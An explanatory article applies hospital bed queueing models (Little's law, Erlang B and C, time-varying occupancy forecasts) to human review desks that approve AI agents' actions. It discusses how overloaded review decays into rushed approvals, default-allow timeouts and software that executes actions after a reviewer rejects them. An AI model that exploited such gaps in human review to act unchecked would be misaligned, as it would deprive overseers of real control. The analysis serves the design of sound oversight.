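# Hospital bed queueing models applied to human review of AI actions

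## Queues, hospital beds and human review of AI actions

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting for service. It estimates delay and crowding from how often cases arrive, how long each one takes and how many people or things are available to handle them. A.K. Erlang developed it in the early twentieth century to work out how much capacity the Danish telephone system needed. Hospital planners later used the same models to decide how many beds to provide, and recent work such as *SARC* (2026) and *Queue & AI* (2026) applies them to people who check what AI systems produce or propose.

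### A ward and a review desk

Take a hospital ward with 20 beds. On an average day four patients arrive, and each stays four days on average.

In the second scene, five people at a company review actions proposed by AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Before an agent sends a payment or deletes a batch of files, it must submit the action to one of the five, who approves or rejects it. The agents propose 48 such actions an hour, and a decision takes five minutes on average. The numbers in both scenes are invented, but the actions are typical. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, lists payments and deletions among the operations that need oversight.

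In queueing theory, a "customer" is whatever needs the service and a "server" is whatever provides it. Green's *Queueing Theory and Modeling* gives the example of emergency patients waiting to be admitted, where the servers are inpatient beds. In human review of AI, the customers are escalations (AI outputs or proposed actions sent to a human for a decision) and the servers are the reviewers. The same four quantities describe both systems.

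| | Ward | Review desk |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 20 beds | 5 reviewers |
| Arrival rate, λ | 4 patients a day | 48 escalations an hour |
| Mean service time | 4 days | 5 minutes, or 1/12 hour |
| Offered load | 4 × 4 = 16 beds | 48 × 1/12 = 4 reviewers |
| Utilization, ρ | 16 / 20 = 0.8 | 4 / 5 = 0.8 |

Service time is how long one case occupies one server, which means length of stay for a bed and review time for a reviewer. Offered load is the arrival rate times the mean service time, or the average number of servers that would be busy if there were always enough. Utilization is offered load divided by the number of servers. When no patients are refused, bed utilization equals average occupancy, for which hospital planners have long used a target of 85%.

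Both systems run at 80% of capacity. On average, that leaves four beds free on the ward but only one reviewer free at the desk, so a few extra cases fill the desk much sooner.

Another difference is that a hospital has limited control over who falls ill, whereas the arrival rate at a review desk depends on a written rule about what to escalate. That rule can change a lot, as it did for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that developers faced dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day and approved 97% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated classifier the default check on most of its plans. Manual approval returns if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

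### Little's law

One result about queues needs almost no assumptions. By Little's law, the average number of cases in a system (L) equals the arrival rate (λ) times the average time a case spends there (W):

L = λW

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a maternity ward with five births a day. Nine mothers in ten stay two days, and the rest stay seven days on average. The mean stay is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5 days, so the ward holds 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 mothers on average.

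The law can be proved by counting patient-days. Let A be the total number of patient-days that mothers spend on the ward over a period of T days, and let N be the number of arrivals. The average number present is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average stay is A/N. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average stay gives A/T, the average number present. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) shows that the law is exact over any finite period, even if the arrival rate varies, and whatever the order of service. Patients already in beds when the period opens count as arrivals, and only days inside the period count towards anyone's stay. Little writes that "we are in the measurement business, not the forecasting business," since the law is exact only once the period's records are complete.

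Offered load is the same multiplication with service time in place of total time in the system, and it has the same weakness of giving only an average. Little and Graves point out that their ward would certainly need more than 13 beds, because the number of mothers varies around 12.5. How many more depends on how much that number varies, and a planner has to assume something about randomness to estimate it.

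### What the models assume

The usual assumption is that arrivals are Poisson, meaning that each case arrives independently of the others. Green gives the example of an emergency department, where one person's broken arm has nothing to do with anyone else's illness. Independent arrivals still vary from day to day. On the 20-bed ward, which averages four admissions a day, Poisson arrivals would bring eight or more patients on about one day in 20 and none on about one day in 55.

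Independence also fixes the amount of variation, since the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. A simple test is therefore the index of dispersion, which is the variance of arrival counts divided by their mean. It is 1 for Poisson arrivals and higher for bursty ones, such as those from an agent that hits an error and proposes the same deletion thirty times in a minute. Green cites studies that checked the Poisson assumption against records of unscheduled arrivals at intensive care units, obstetrics units and emergency departments. These studies give hospitals good grounds for the assumption, but they don't show whether it holds for escalations.

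"Stationary" means that the system's statistical properties do not change over time. Hospitals are often not stationary. One surgical intensive care unit that Green describes admitted 1.44 patients on an average Sunday and 4.40 on an average Friday. A model that used the weekly average would overestimate delays on quiet days and underestimate them on busy ones.

The two assumptions can fail separately. Patients may arrive independently of one another while the arrival rate rises and falls through the week. Green's remedy is to apply the Poisson model to shorter stretches in which the rate is fairly constant. Counts pooled from quiet and busy days will have an index of dispersion above 1 even if every patient arrived independently, so a high index does not by itself show which assumption failed.

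The model also needs an assumption about service times, and the most convenient is that they follow an exponential distribution. This distribution is "memoryless", meaning that a patient who has already stayed six days has the same expected time left as one who came in this morning. Its standard deviation equals its mean, and Green reports that obstetric stays come very close to this in practice. In the textbook ward of Little and Graves, however, the standard deviation is 1.5 days against a mean of 2.5, if the long stays all last exactly seven days.

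The simple models also assume that the length of the queue doesn't affect service times. Little and Graves make this assumption explicit for a person answering email, who they assume works at about the same rate "independent of the backlog of unread messages." At a review desk, the backlog is the escalations that have arrived but that nobody has decided. The assumption is fairly natural for a hospital bed, although doctors can discharge people early, but it is much less obvious for a person with a growing list of approvals.

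In 1953 David Kendall proposed a notation that records these choices with three symbols, one each for arrivals, service times and number of servers. M stands for Markovian, or memoryless, and G for general, meaning any distribution.

- **M/M/c** has Poisson arrivals, exponential service times and c identical servers drawing on one queue. It needs only three numbers (arrival rate, mean service time and c), which is a large part of its appeal. Some authors, Green among them, write s for c.
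- **M/G/1** has Poisson arrivals, any distribution of service times and a single server, such as one reviewer working alone.
- **M/G/∞** has Poisson arrivals, any distribution of service times and unlimited servers. Nobody ever waits. No hospital is like that, but the model gives the number of beds that patients would occupy if beds never ran out, and a planner can compare that number with the beds that exist.

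### When every server is busy

A case that arrives at a full system can wait, be turned away, or be squeezed in. The same overload appears in different records depending on the choice.

M/M/c describes waiting. A patient stays in the emergency department until a bed is free, and an agent's action stays on hold until a reviewer gets to it. Software can easily keep actions on hold, so their queue has, for practical purposes, unlimited room. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a developer can store the state of a paused run and resume it when the decision arrives, and Cloudflare says its approval gates can hold a task for months.

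Turning cases away calls for a different model, the "loss" model, in which there is no waiting room and a case leaves if every server is busy. Green cites a study that used one to compare admission policies for intensive care. Review desks more often lose cases through a time limit, after which the software automatically denies or allows an undecided escalation. Queueing theorists call this abandonment, because the case joins the queue before leaving it. The outcome at the limit is configurable. Agno's *Confirmation Timeout*, a code example for an agent framework, has a step that deletes old records and offers three outcomes if nobody answers: run the step anyway, skip it, or cancel the whole workflow. The example skips the step after ten seconds. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to "fail closed" when a review times out, meaning the action does not run. Allowing the action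 by default also keeps the backlog short, but lets actions run unreviewed.

Squeezing in means serving the case with capacity that does not officially exist. Green describes patients on gurneys in hallways, overflow beds in a neighbouring unit and early discharges, and notes that nurses are then likely to be severely strained, so each patient gets less attention. Corridor care is now routine enough in England to have its own statistics, which count patients who receive at least 45 minutes of care in a corridor. *'Deeply concerning' data reveals corridor care affects three in 100 patients* (Public Finance, 2026) reports more than 2,200 emergency patients a day in May 2026. *More than 3,000 people a day treated in corridors in June* (Morning Star, 2026) reports 2,432 a day in emergency departments and 749 on other wards. *Corridor care entrenched as NHS heads towards winter, says RCN* (Royal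 College of Nursing, 2026) puts September's total at nearly 100,000 instances.

A full hospital can put extra patients in corridors. Overloaded reviewers fit in extra cases by spending less time on each, which leaves much less of a trace because the backlog stays low, nothing times out, and every escalation has a human decision attached. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes preventing this by setting a maximum review load per reviewer. When a reviewer's load exceeds the maximum, the operator would have to add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

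### Review before an action and review afterwards

The analysis so far assumes that actions wait for review, but many systems run at least some actions first and review them afterward. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) separates approval before execution from review after it, and adds a mixed pattern in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or low confidence, halts it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them. Searches need no approval. File changes go ahead with a notice to the user, who can reverse them. Deleting data or sending money requires explicit approval first.

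Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals begins with human review before the AI's decisions take effect and later moves to review afterward. Under the state's agreement with the company Legion on psychiatric maintenance drugs, a physician checks each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the physician and the AI must agree on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions are sent, with an agreement threshold of 99%, and then check random samples once a month.

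When people review actions before they are carried out, slow review holds up work, so somebody is likely to notice and complain. If the review happens afterwards, work continues, but a delay leaves bad actions in place for longer. The wait for review then matters relative to the time left to undo the action, a comparison that *SARC* builds into its design. If reviewers check only a sample of actions, whoever sets the sample size also sets the arrival rate and can keep it low enough to avoid overloading them.

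Reviewing an action beforehand works only if the software holds the action until the reviewer approves it. Some software doesn't, and no staffing model can make up for that. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) audited agent systems and found four public workflows, built with the automation tool n8n, that carried out the protected action after the reviewer had clicked Reject. It also found that in 7 of 300 paired approvals, the approved work remained unfinished.

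### Which predictions need which assumptions

The simplest queueing models, fixed-rate models, assume that the arrival rate and mean service time stay the same however long the queue gets. Three of their predictions, called saturation predictions here, matter most for planning: delay rises steeply as utilization nears 1; larger pools of beds or reviewers can run safely at higher utilization; and above 1 the backlog grows without limit or cases are turned away. Because each prediction rests on its own assumptions, and a review desk may satisfy only some of them, the question of whether "queueing theory applies" to human review is too vague to test.

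| Prediction | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Average number in the system = arrival rate × average time there | Complete records for one period |
| Above utilization 1, the backlog grows or cases go undecided | A mean service time that does not fall under pressure, and no extra servers |
| Delay rises steeply as utilization nears 1 | The same, plus stable average rates and some irregularity in arrivals or service times |
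| Larger pools can run at higher utilization | The same, plus largely independent arrivals and one shared queue |
| A specific figure, such as the share of cases that will wait | Stationary Poisson arrivals and a known distribution of service times |

The entries in the right-hand column are derived from the conditions, but only measurement can show whether a working review desk meets them. A simulation can show what would happen if it didn't, but only under the other assumptions its programmer chose.

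Suppose that escalations at the five-person desk rise from 48 to 75 an hour. At five minutes per review, the reviewers can clear 60 an hour, so utilization is 1.25 and the backlog should grow by 15 an hour, or 120 over an eight-hour shift. If the log shows no such growth, no expired time limits and no extra staff, then the average review has shrunk to four minutes or less. We cannot tell from the fixed-rate models whether four-minute reviews lead to more misses (harmful actions or faulty outputs that a reviewer approves), because these models treat every completed review as equally good.

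## How fixed-rate models predict when a ward fills

The 20-bed ward described earlier, with its offered load of 16, still fills up at times. Two formulas estimate how often. Erlang B applies to the loss model, in which a full ward turns patients away, and Erlang C applies to the M/M/c model, in which patients wait for a bed.

### Refusals: Erlang B

Let a be the offered load, c the number of beds and S the mean stay. When k beds are occupied, new patients arrive at rate λ and take the number up to k + 1. When k + 1 beds are occupied, each patient leaves at rate 1/S, so the number falls back to k at rate (k + 1)/S. Over a long period the ward must go up from k to k + 1 as often as it comes back down. If P(k) is the share of time with exactly k beds occupied, then

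λ × P(k) = P(k + 1) × (k + 1)/S

Since λS is the offered load, P(k + 1) equals P(k) times a/(k + 1). Working up from an empty ward makes P(k) proportional to a^k/k!. Dividing by the sum over all possible values of k gives the share of time that every bed is taken:

B(c, a) = (a^c/c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c/c!)

Poisson arrivals are as likely at one moment as at another, so B is also the share of patients the ward turns away. The argument above assumes exponential stays, but the formula holds for any distribution of stays with the same mean, so a planner needs only the arrival rate, the mean stay and the number of beds.

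Factorials become huge for large wards, so it is easier to compute B by adding one bed at a time:

B(0, a) = 1

B(k, a) = a × B(k − 1, a) ÷ (k + a × B(k − 1, a))

With an offered load of 16, a ward with one bed refuses 16/17 of its patients, or 94%. The refusal rate falls to 44% with ten beds, 21% with fifteen and 6.4% with twenty. The 20-bed ward therefore turns away about one patient every four days. Its average occupancy is 75%, below its utilization of 80%, because refused patients occupy no beds.

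A planner can also set a refusal rate and calculate the load a ward can take. At 5% refusals, ten beds can take an offered load of 6.2 and 40 beds can take 34.6. Average occupancy, which counts only admitted patients, is 59% on the small ward and 82% on the large one. Four separate ten-bed wards can together take an offered load of 24.9, so merging them into one 40-bed ward allows 39% more demand at the same refusal rate.

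### Waits: Erlang C

If patients wait for a bed, the full ward can have a queue of any length behind it. Erlang C gives the probability that a new arrival has to wait:

C(c, a) = (a^c/c! × 1/(1 − ρ)) ÷ (1 + a + … + a^(c−1)/(c − 1)! + a^c/c! × 1/(1 − ρ))

Erlang C uses the same terms as Erlang B, except that the term for a full ward is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ). C can also be calculated from B, as C = B ÷ (1 − ρ(1 − B)). For the 20-bed ward, C is 0.064 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.936), or 0.26. About one patient in four waits, whereas a ward that refused patients when full would turn away about one in 16.

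The same factor sets the length of the wait. While all c beds are occupied, patients leave at a combined rate of c/S, however many people are queueing. By the same up-and-down argument as before, a queue of three is ρ times as common as a queue of two, a queue of four is ρ times as common as a queue of three, and so on. A patient who arrives at a full ward therefore finds ρ/(1 − ρ) others waiting on average. One bed has to come free for each of them and another for the newcomer, which makes

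1 + ρ/(1 − ρ) = 1/(1 − ρ)

discharges. On a full ward discharges come S/c apart on average, so

mean wait of those who wait = (S/c) × 1/(1 − ρ)

On the 20-bed ward, S/c is 0.2 days and 1/(1 − ρ) is 5, so patients who have to wait for a bed wait one day on average. Three-quarters of patients get a bed immediately, so the average wait across all patients is about six hours. The table shows the results of both formulas for the same ward as demand rises.

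| Patients a day | Utilization | Share who wait | Mean wait, all patients | Share refused if nobody can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 0.80 | 26% | 6 hours | 6% |
| 4.50 | 0.90 | 55% | 26 hours | 11% |
| 4.75 | 0.95 | 76% | 3 days | 13% |
| 4.95 | 0.99 | 95% | 19 days | 15% |

Between the last two rows, one extra patient every five days adds 16 days to the average wait. This is the saturation prediction that delay rises steeply as utilization nears 1. The 19-day wait is a long-run average, though, and a queue that long would take years of unchanged demand to develop fully. Refusals rise much more gently, because patients who are turned away don't add to the ward's load. A hospital that diverts patients elsewhere can therefore be badly short of beds without having a queue.

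Unlike Erlang B, Erlang C does depend on the distribution of stays. Proudlove (2024), in *The 85% bed occupancy fallacy*, a talk for health service analysts in England, gives an approximation for other distributions:

mean wait ≈ (v² + w²)/2 × ρ^(√(2(c + 1)) − 1) ÷ (c(1 − ρ)) × S

Here v is the standard deviation of the times between arrivals divided by their mean, and w is the same ratio for lengths of stay. Both are 1 when arrivals are Poisson and stays are exponential, and the formula then gives a wait of about seven hours for the 20-bed ward, an hour more than the exact answer. In Little and Graves's maternity ward, where w is 0.6, the first term drops to 0.68 and the wait is about a third shorter. Because the formula multiplies variation by utilization, a hospital can shorten the wait without adding a bed by making admissions or stays more regular.

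Above a utilization of 1, Erlang C gives no steady-state result because the queue keeps growing. If six patients a day arrive at the 20-bed ward, which can discharge at most five, the queue grows by one patient a day for as long as the demand lasts. Erlang B still works and predicts that the ward will refuse 26% of patients. Average occupancy would be 89%, which suggests a few spare beds even though demand exceeds capacity by a fifth.

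### Square-root staffing and pooling

If beds never ran out, the number occupied would follow a Poisson distribution with mean a and standard deviation √a. The spare beds that a ward needs to absorb random variation therefore grow with the square root of its load:

c ≈ a + β√a

The planner chooses β, and a larger β means fewer waits. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) describes this rule as now well known. Erlang studied the setting behind it, which Halfin and Whitt later formalized.

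With β = 1, an offered load of 4 needs 6 beds, a load of 16 needs 20 and a load of 100 needs 110. Utilization rises from 0.67 to 0.80 to 0.91, yet the share of patients who wait, calculated with Erlang C, falls slightly from 28% to 26% to 24%. If stays last four days, patients who have to wait do so for two days on average in the smallest ward and about ten hours in the largest. The model therefore predicts that larger pools can run safely at higher utilization.

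*Reducing the length of postnatal hospital stay* compares two wards that each plan for 50% more admissions than average. One averages 20 admissions a day and seldom gets 30, while the other averages six and often gets nine or more. If admissions are Poisson, the large ward gets at least 30 on about 2% of days, and the small ward gets at least nine on about 15%.

The benefit of pooling depends on surges in one part of the pool coinciding with lulls in another. Influenza would fill every medical ward at once, so pooling them would help much less than the formula suggests. The beds also have to be interchangeable. In *Does a speciality ward structure remain a sustainable approach*, Williams, Allen and colleagues (2012) ran a simulation with data from a hospital on England's south coast. They found that separate specialty wards had more volatile demand than a single pool and needed to run at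 around 70% occupancy. The hospital had already improvised a form of pooling by putting medical patients in a converted day-surgery ward, but this spread the doctors more thinly and required temporary nurses.

Merging units also saves only the spare beds that they no longer need. Kakad, Utley and Dahl (2023), in *Using stochastic simulation modelling to study occupancy levels*, simulated mergers of the small municipal units that Norway set up to keep patients out of hospital. Mergers allowed up to 20% fewer beds but were unlikely to increase the average number of patients by much, because the units were already turning few people away.

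### The 85% rule

Under both formulas, the right occupancy depends on the size of the ward and on how much waiting or refusal the hospital will accept, but many health systems have adopted one figure for all wards, usually 85%. Bain, Taylor and colleagues traced the figure through the emergency medicine literature in *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy* (*Medical Journal of Australia*, 2010). In a 2004 position paper, the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine credited Erlang's theory with showing that "systems are most efficient when they operate at 85% capacity", and applied this to bank tellers and to ticket booths at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. The College's source was a 1999 simulation by Bagust, Place and Posnett, although US federal planners had adopted an 85% target about two decades earlier.

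Bagust and colleagues built their model in a spreadsheet with data from two English district hospitals. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the model had a notional pool of 200 emergency beds, any of which could take any patient, and it tracked admissions and discharges by the day. The main experiments left out planned admissions, which lower the average occupancy of real hospitals at weekends. Bagust and colleagues concluded that risks "are discernible when average bed occupancy rates exceed about 85%", and that at 90% or more a hospital could expect regular shortages and occasional crises. Keegan (2010) reports in *Hospital bed occupancy* that at 85% the simulated hospital ran short of beds on four days a year.

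The simulation's result is reasonable for a pool of 200 interchangeable beds and agrees well with Erlang C. The formula predicts that all 200 beds will be full about 1.5% of the time at 85% utilization and about 9% of the time at 90%. For a 20-bed ward at 85% utilization, however, it predicts that every bed will be full 39% of the time, so it was a mistake to apply the simulation's result to wards of that size.

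Bain and colleagues wrote that no professional queueing theorist would support the college's statement. They agreed that a hospital cannot run close to 100% occupancy for long without delaying admissions, but objected that occupancy and the refusal rate are both outputs of a queueing model, determined by the arrivals, the lengths of stay and the number of beds. A planner should therefore start from those inputs and weigh refusing a patient against keeping a bed empty. They also cited a public inquiry into hospitals in New South Wales, which had criticized the theory behind the 85% figure for ignoring how people change their behaviour under work pressure.

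Three emergency physicians, Mountain, Fatovich and McCarthy (2010), replied in a letter also headed *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy*. They accepted many of the points about modelling as true "in an academic sense" but denied that 85% was a myth. They argued from experience that reported occupancies of around 85% or above routinely led to patients losing access to care. They added that reported figures tended to understate how full hospitals were, because they could include closed or unusable beds, and that occupancy at major hospitals swung by 15% to 20% within a day. Patients were dying for lack of beds, they argued, and action should not have to wait for a perfect model.

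Keegan took a position between the two, calling 85% a reasonable starting point that might need to change over time and between hospitals. Among the 20 largest general hospitals with emergency departments in New South Wales, those with higher occupancy tended to perform worse at admitting emergency patients (r = −0.48). This measured association across hospitals does not identify 85% as the point where problems begin. In his reply, Bain (2010) agreed that patients were being harmed and asked how anyone would enforce the limit, and what a manager should do if a ward reached 86%.

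Queueing theory doesn't contradict the physicians' evidence of harm in crowded hospitals, which supports having more beds, as Bain also wanted. But the theory does undermine the use of 85% as a safe occupancy level for an ordinary ward. Small wards need to be emptier than that, so for them the 85% level works against the physicians' own aims. In *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, Pratt and Wood (2021) simulated wards with independent arrivals and lengths of stay fitted to patient records from all of England. The appropriate average occupancy was between 45% and 79% for a 15-bed ward and between 64% and 84% for a 50-bed ward. For a 25-bed gynaecology ward, it was 57–58% if the ward could exceed its capacity on 2% of days, and only 62–63% if it could do so on 5% of days.

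Proudlove describes a children's ward near Manchester with 34 beds and an average occupancy of 54%. By the 85% rule, it has 12 beds too many. Using Erlang's equations, he estimates that all 34 beds are full 0.1% of the time. He estimates that cutting the ward to 22 beds would raise occupancy to 85% and leave no free bed for 34% of the children who needed one.

English hospitals as a whole have moved well past the rule, though large hospitals can argue that it is too strict for them. *A compartmental model to describe acute medical in-patient flow through a hospital* reports that National Health Service occupancy in the third quarter of the financial year rose from 87.7% in 2010/11 to 92% in 2019/20. The service counts occupied beds at midnight, so these averages don't show how occupancy changes during the day. Staff impressions can be just as misleading. A nurse told Williams and colleagues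 that her assessment unit was always 100% full, but they found six empty beds when they checked straight after the interview.

### Checking the models against hospital records

Erlang's formulas and Pratt and Wood's simulation all assume independent arrivals, so they need checking against real wards. In the 2010 paper *Dimensioning hospital wards using the Erlang loss model*, the Dutch researchers de Bruin, Bekker, van Zanten and Koole compared Erlang B with hospital data from 2004 to 2006. They judged the model valid for assessing the size of nursing units and built a planning tool on it. They also concluded that giving every ward the same occupancy target, often 85%, was unrealistic and could lead small units to refuse too many patients.

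Refusals are the hardest part of the model to check because hospitals often don't record the patients they turn away. Kakad and colleagues, for example, had to estimate refusals in Norway from their own simulation. Researchers can use records of admissions and stays to compare predicted with actual occupancy. But recorded admissions leave out refused patients, so using admissions as the arrival rate underestimates demand, most of all on the fullest wards. Good agreement on occupancy is therefore only indirect evidence that a predicted refusal rate is right.

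The more serious criticism is that both Erlang models free a bed the moment its patient recovers. Dong and Perry point out in *Queueing Models for Patient-flow Dynamics in Inpatient Wards* that in a real hospital a doctor first has to approve the discharge, usually on a morning round. Paperwork and transport then take several more hours, and most patients leave in a batch in the afternoon. Someone who recovers just after the round keeps the bed for another day.

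On a ward that is always full, every new patient gets a bed at the afternoon discharge time and leaves at the same time on a later day, so each stay lasts a whole number of days. Suppose patients take five days to recover on average and leave five hours after the round. Dong and Perry's formula gives an average stay of about 5.7 days, compared with 5.2 days if the five-hour delay is simply added to the recovery time. The ward loses roughly an eighth of its capacity, mostly because recovered patients wait for the next round. In another example, Dong and Perry put the effective utilization of a 216-bed ward at about 93%, compared with 80% when only recovery time is counted. In their simulation of that ward, a queue formed every day.

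Dong and Perry tested their model on a 43-bed ward in a large Israeli hospital, where the round ended at about 10 a.m. and most patients left at around 4 p.m. The model followed the average rise and fall of occupancy through the day. A standard model with exponential stays and an arrival rate that varied by the hour moved in the opposite direction, and reached its lowest point at about the time the real ward was fullest. It also predicted no queue. Both models were "fluid" versions, which treat patients as a continuous flow and leave out random variation. That simplification partly explains the missing queue, and Erlang C would have predicted some waiting. The wrong daily pattern is harder to explain this way. However, Dong and Perry estimated their recovery time from the same ward's occupancy, so the comparison is better evidence of how well the model can describe a ward than of how well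 it would forecast a new one.

*Use of a Novel Patient-Flow Model to Optimize Hospital Bed Capacity* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) simulates this model, with random variation, for three groups of beds at a large urban academic hospital in the United States. Managers wanted the average wait for a bed to be no more than 30 to 60 minutes.

| | Medicine | Cardiology | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
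| Beds at the time | 172 | 32 | 20 |
| Occupancy at the time | 97% | 97% | 85% |
| Average wait at the time | 232 minutes | 333 minutes | 166 minutes |
| Beds needed for the target | 182–188 | 41–43 | 23–25 |
| Occupancy at the target | 89–92% | 74–79% | 72–78% |

The observation unit was already at exactly 85% occupancy, and its patients waited nearly three hours. The medicine beds could run fuller than 85% and still meet the target. Hu and colleagues concluded that no single occupancy is best for every unit. They found that removing one more bed would add over half an hour to the average wait once occupancy reached 99% for medicine, 87% for cardiology and 85% for observation. So a model with a much more realistic account of discharges still shows that delay rises steeply and that larger units can run fuller, but including the discharge process changes the occupancy at which the rise begins.

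The model fit the medicine beds well, accounting for 78.5% of the hour-to-hour variation in admission delay. But it predicted that every bed would be full during the hours of long delays, while the hospital's count never showed average occupancy reaching 100%. Hu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the count, which could miss beds that were between patients or temporarily closed. That is plausible, but it means they trusted the model over the data on this point. The model also assumes that average rates stay the same from day to day, and *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning Using $M_t/G_t/\infty$ Queueing Models* (2025) warns that steady-state models miss short periods of overload when demand changes.

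The hospital acted on the results and added 20 medicine beds in August and September 2018. In its worst months before that, it diverted ambulances more than half the time. In October and November, it diverted them less than 20% of the time. But the hospital increased its medical and nursing cover during the same period, and two months of data with no comparison hospital are not enough to separate the effect of the beds from that of the extra staff.

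## How occupancy is forecast when admissions change over time

Erlang's formulas assume a steady arrival rate, which an epidemic doesn't have. Green handled changing rates by applying the model to shorter periods. That fails when the rate changes a lot during a single stay, because the patients in hospital today arrived at different rates over several weeks. Forecasters instead use the M/G/∞ model, which assumes unlimited beds, and let the arrival rate vary. They call this version Mt/G/∞, where the t stands for time.

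### Adding up past admissions

In this model, expected occupancy is the sum of all past admissions, each weighted by the chance that the patient is still there. Suppose a hospital admitted ten patients today, eight yesterday and six the day before, and the chances that they are still there are 100%, 90% and 80%. Those three days contribute 10 + 7.2 + 4.8 = 22 patients, and earlier days add more. In continuous time the sum becomes an integral over every past moment u:

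m(t) = ∫ λ(u) × P(D > t − u) du, for u from −∞ to t

Here m(t) is the expected occupancy at time t, λ(u) is the arrival rate at time u, and D is the length of one patient's stay, so P(D > t − u) is the chance that someone admitted at time u is still in hospital at time t. If the arrival rate is constant, the integral reduces to the offered load. If arrivals are Poisson and stays are independent, the number of patients present follows a Poisson distribution with mean m(t).

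A 100-bed hospital that turns patients away when full records an occupancy of 100 whether 100 or 150 people need a bed. Because the model assumes unlimited beds, it calculates how many people need one, even when that number exceeds the hospital's capacity. *Flattening the curve* (Palomo, Pender and colleagues, 2023) applied the model in this way to the demand for beds, ventilators and staff during COVID-19.

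### When admissions double every five days

Take a 100-bed hospital in a growing epidemic. It admits 20 patients today, admissions double every five days, and stays are exponential with a mean of ten days. The growth rate is ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139 a day, so admissions x days ago were 20e^(−0.139x). The chance that a patient is still there after x days is e^(−0.1x). Expected occupancy is then

m = 20 × ∫ e^(−0.139x) × e^(−0.1x) dx, for x from 0 to ∞

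 = 20 ÷ (0.139 + 0.1) ≈ 84

Occupancy is about 4.2 times the current daily admissions, or about 84 patients at 20 admissions a day. The fixed-rate formula multiplies daily admissions by the ten-day stay and gives 200, which is much too high because half of all patients admitted so far arrived in the last five days, and the hospital has not had time to accumulate long-stay patients.

A planner who used the fixed-rate figure would expect the beds to run out about six days too early, because occupancy must double another one and a quarter times to reach that figure. While growth continues, a hospital with twice as many beds fills only five days later.

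The shape of the length-of-stay distribution matters too. If every stay lasted exactly ten days, the same calculation would give 108 patients instead of 84, and the hospital would already be short of beds. Under Erlang B, only the mean stay matters. Eick, Massey and Whitt (1993), in *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue*, showed that this no longer holds when the arrival rate changes. More variable stays mean fewer patients in hospital after admissions have been rising, and more patients after admissions have been falling.

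These forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that growth will continue. Meares and Jones (2020), in *When a system breaks*, combined Little's law with uninterrupted exponential growth to estimate Australia's need for intensive care beds, based on the situation in late March 2020. *Australian ICUs will be at overcapacity by 5 April, says modelling study* (Hospital + Healthcare, 2020) reports that they assumed an average stay of ten days and expected demand to exceed the country's roughly 2,200 beds around 5 April if public health measures failed to slow the spread. Because the forecast applied only if those measures failed, a later shortage, or none at all, would not show that the queueing model was wrong.

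### Why occupancy peaks after admissions

Suppose admissions in the example stop growing today and stay at 20 a day. About eight of the 84 patients leave each day at first, so the hospital continues to fill. Expected occupancy passes 100 in a day and a half, reaches 130 after five days and 157 after ten, and eventually levels off at about 200. The hospital runs out of beds almost as soon as it would have if admissions had kept doubling.

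With exponential stays, occupancy changes at a rate of

λ(t) − m(t)/S

where S is the mean stay. The first term is admissions and the second is discharges. Occupancy rises for as long as admissions exceed discharges, even if admissions are already falling, and it peaks when the two are equal.

Palomo and colleagues calculated how long peak occupancy lags peak admissions in a bell-shaped wave of 100 patients, with exponential stays averaging ten days. Admissions peak at 20 a day on day 10. Occupancy peaks at 68 patients almost three days later, when admissions have fallen to about seven a day. They then spread the same 100 patients over a wave twice as wide, which halved peak admissions but cut peak occupancy by only 23%, to 53. The lag grew to four and a half days. For one-day stays, the same flattening cut peak occupancy by 47%, so a hospital gains less from a lower peak in admissions when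 patients stay longer.

For exponentially distributed stays, the lag never exceeds the mean stay and approaches it as the wave flattens. If every stay lasts exactly ten days, the lag is five days, because the hospital then holds everyone admitted in the past ten days, and that number is greatest when those ten days are centred on the peak in admissions.

Occupancy also falls slowly after the peak. If admissions stopped and stays were exponentially distributed with a mean of ten days, about half of the patients would still be in hospital a week later. *From individual-based epidemic models to McKendrick-von Foerster PDEs* (2020) reports this pattern in COVID-19 data, where the number of occupied beds "rises fast but falls slowly". A model in which nearly all stays were close to one typical length did not reproduce it. Palomo and colleagues' comparison with real outbreaks is weaker evidence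 for the lag in bed occupancy, because it used confirmed infections and deaths instead of admissions and occupancy.

### Forecasts in four Dutch hospitals

All these calculations assume the admissions curve is known, but a forecaster has to predict it. In the example, 76 of today's 84 patients should still be there tomorrow, and 51 in five days. Tomorrow's occupancy therefore depends mostly on people already in hospital. Occupancy in five days will be 168 if admissions keep doubling and 130 if they level off now, so that forecast depends mostly on a guess about new admissions.

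One approach is to model the epidemic. *EpiBeds* (Overton, Pellis and colleagues, 2021) links a model of infections in England to a model of patients' paths through hospital. It provided the National Health Service with weekly forecasts of admissions and bed occupancy in all four UK nations.

Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units*, needed only the times of admissions, transfers and discharges from each hospital's own records. They fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the cumulative number of admissions and extended it a few days ahead. They estimated lengths of stay with a method that includes patients who haven't left yet, because omitting them would bias the estimate towards short stays. They modelled the ward and the intensive care unit as two linked infinite-server queues, because patients move between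 them, and simulated each forecast 1,000 times.

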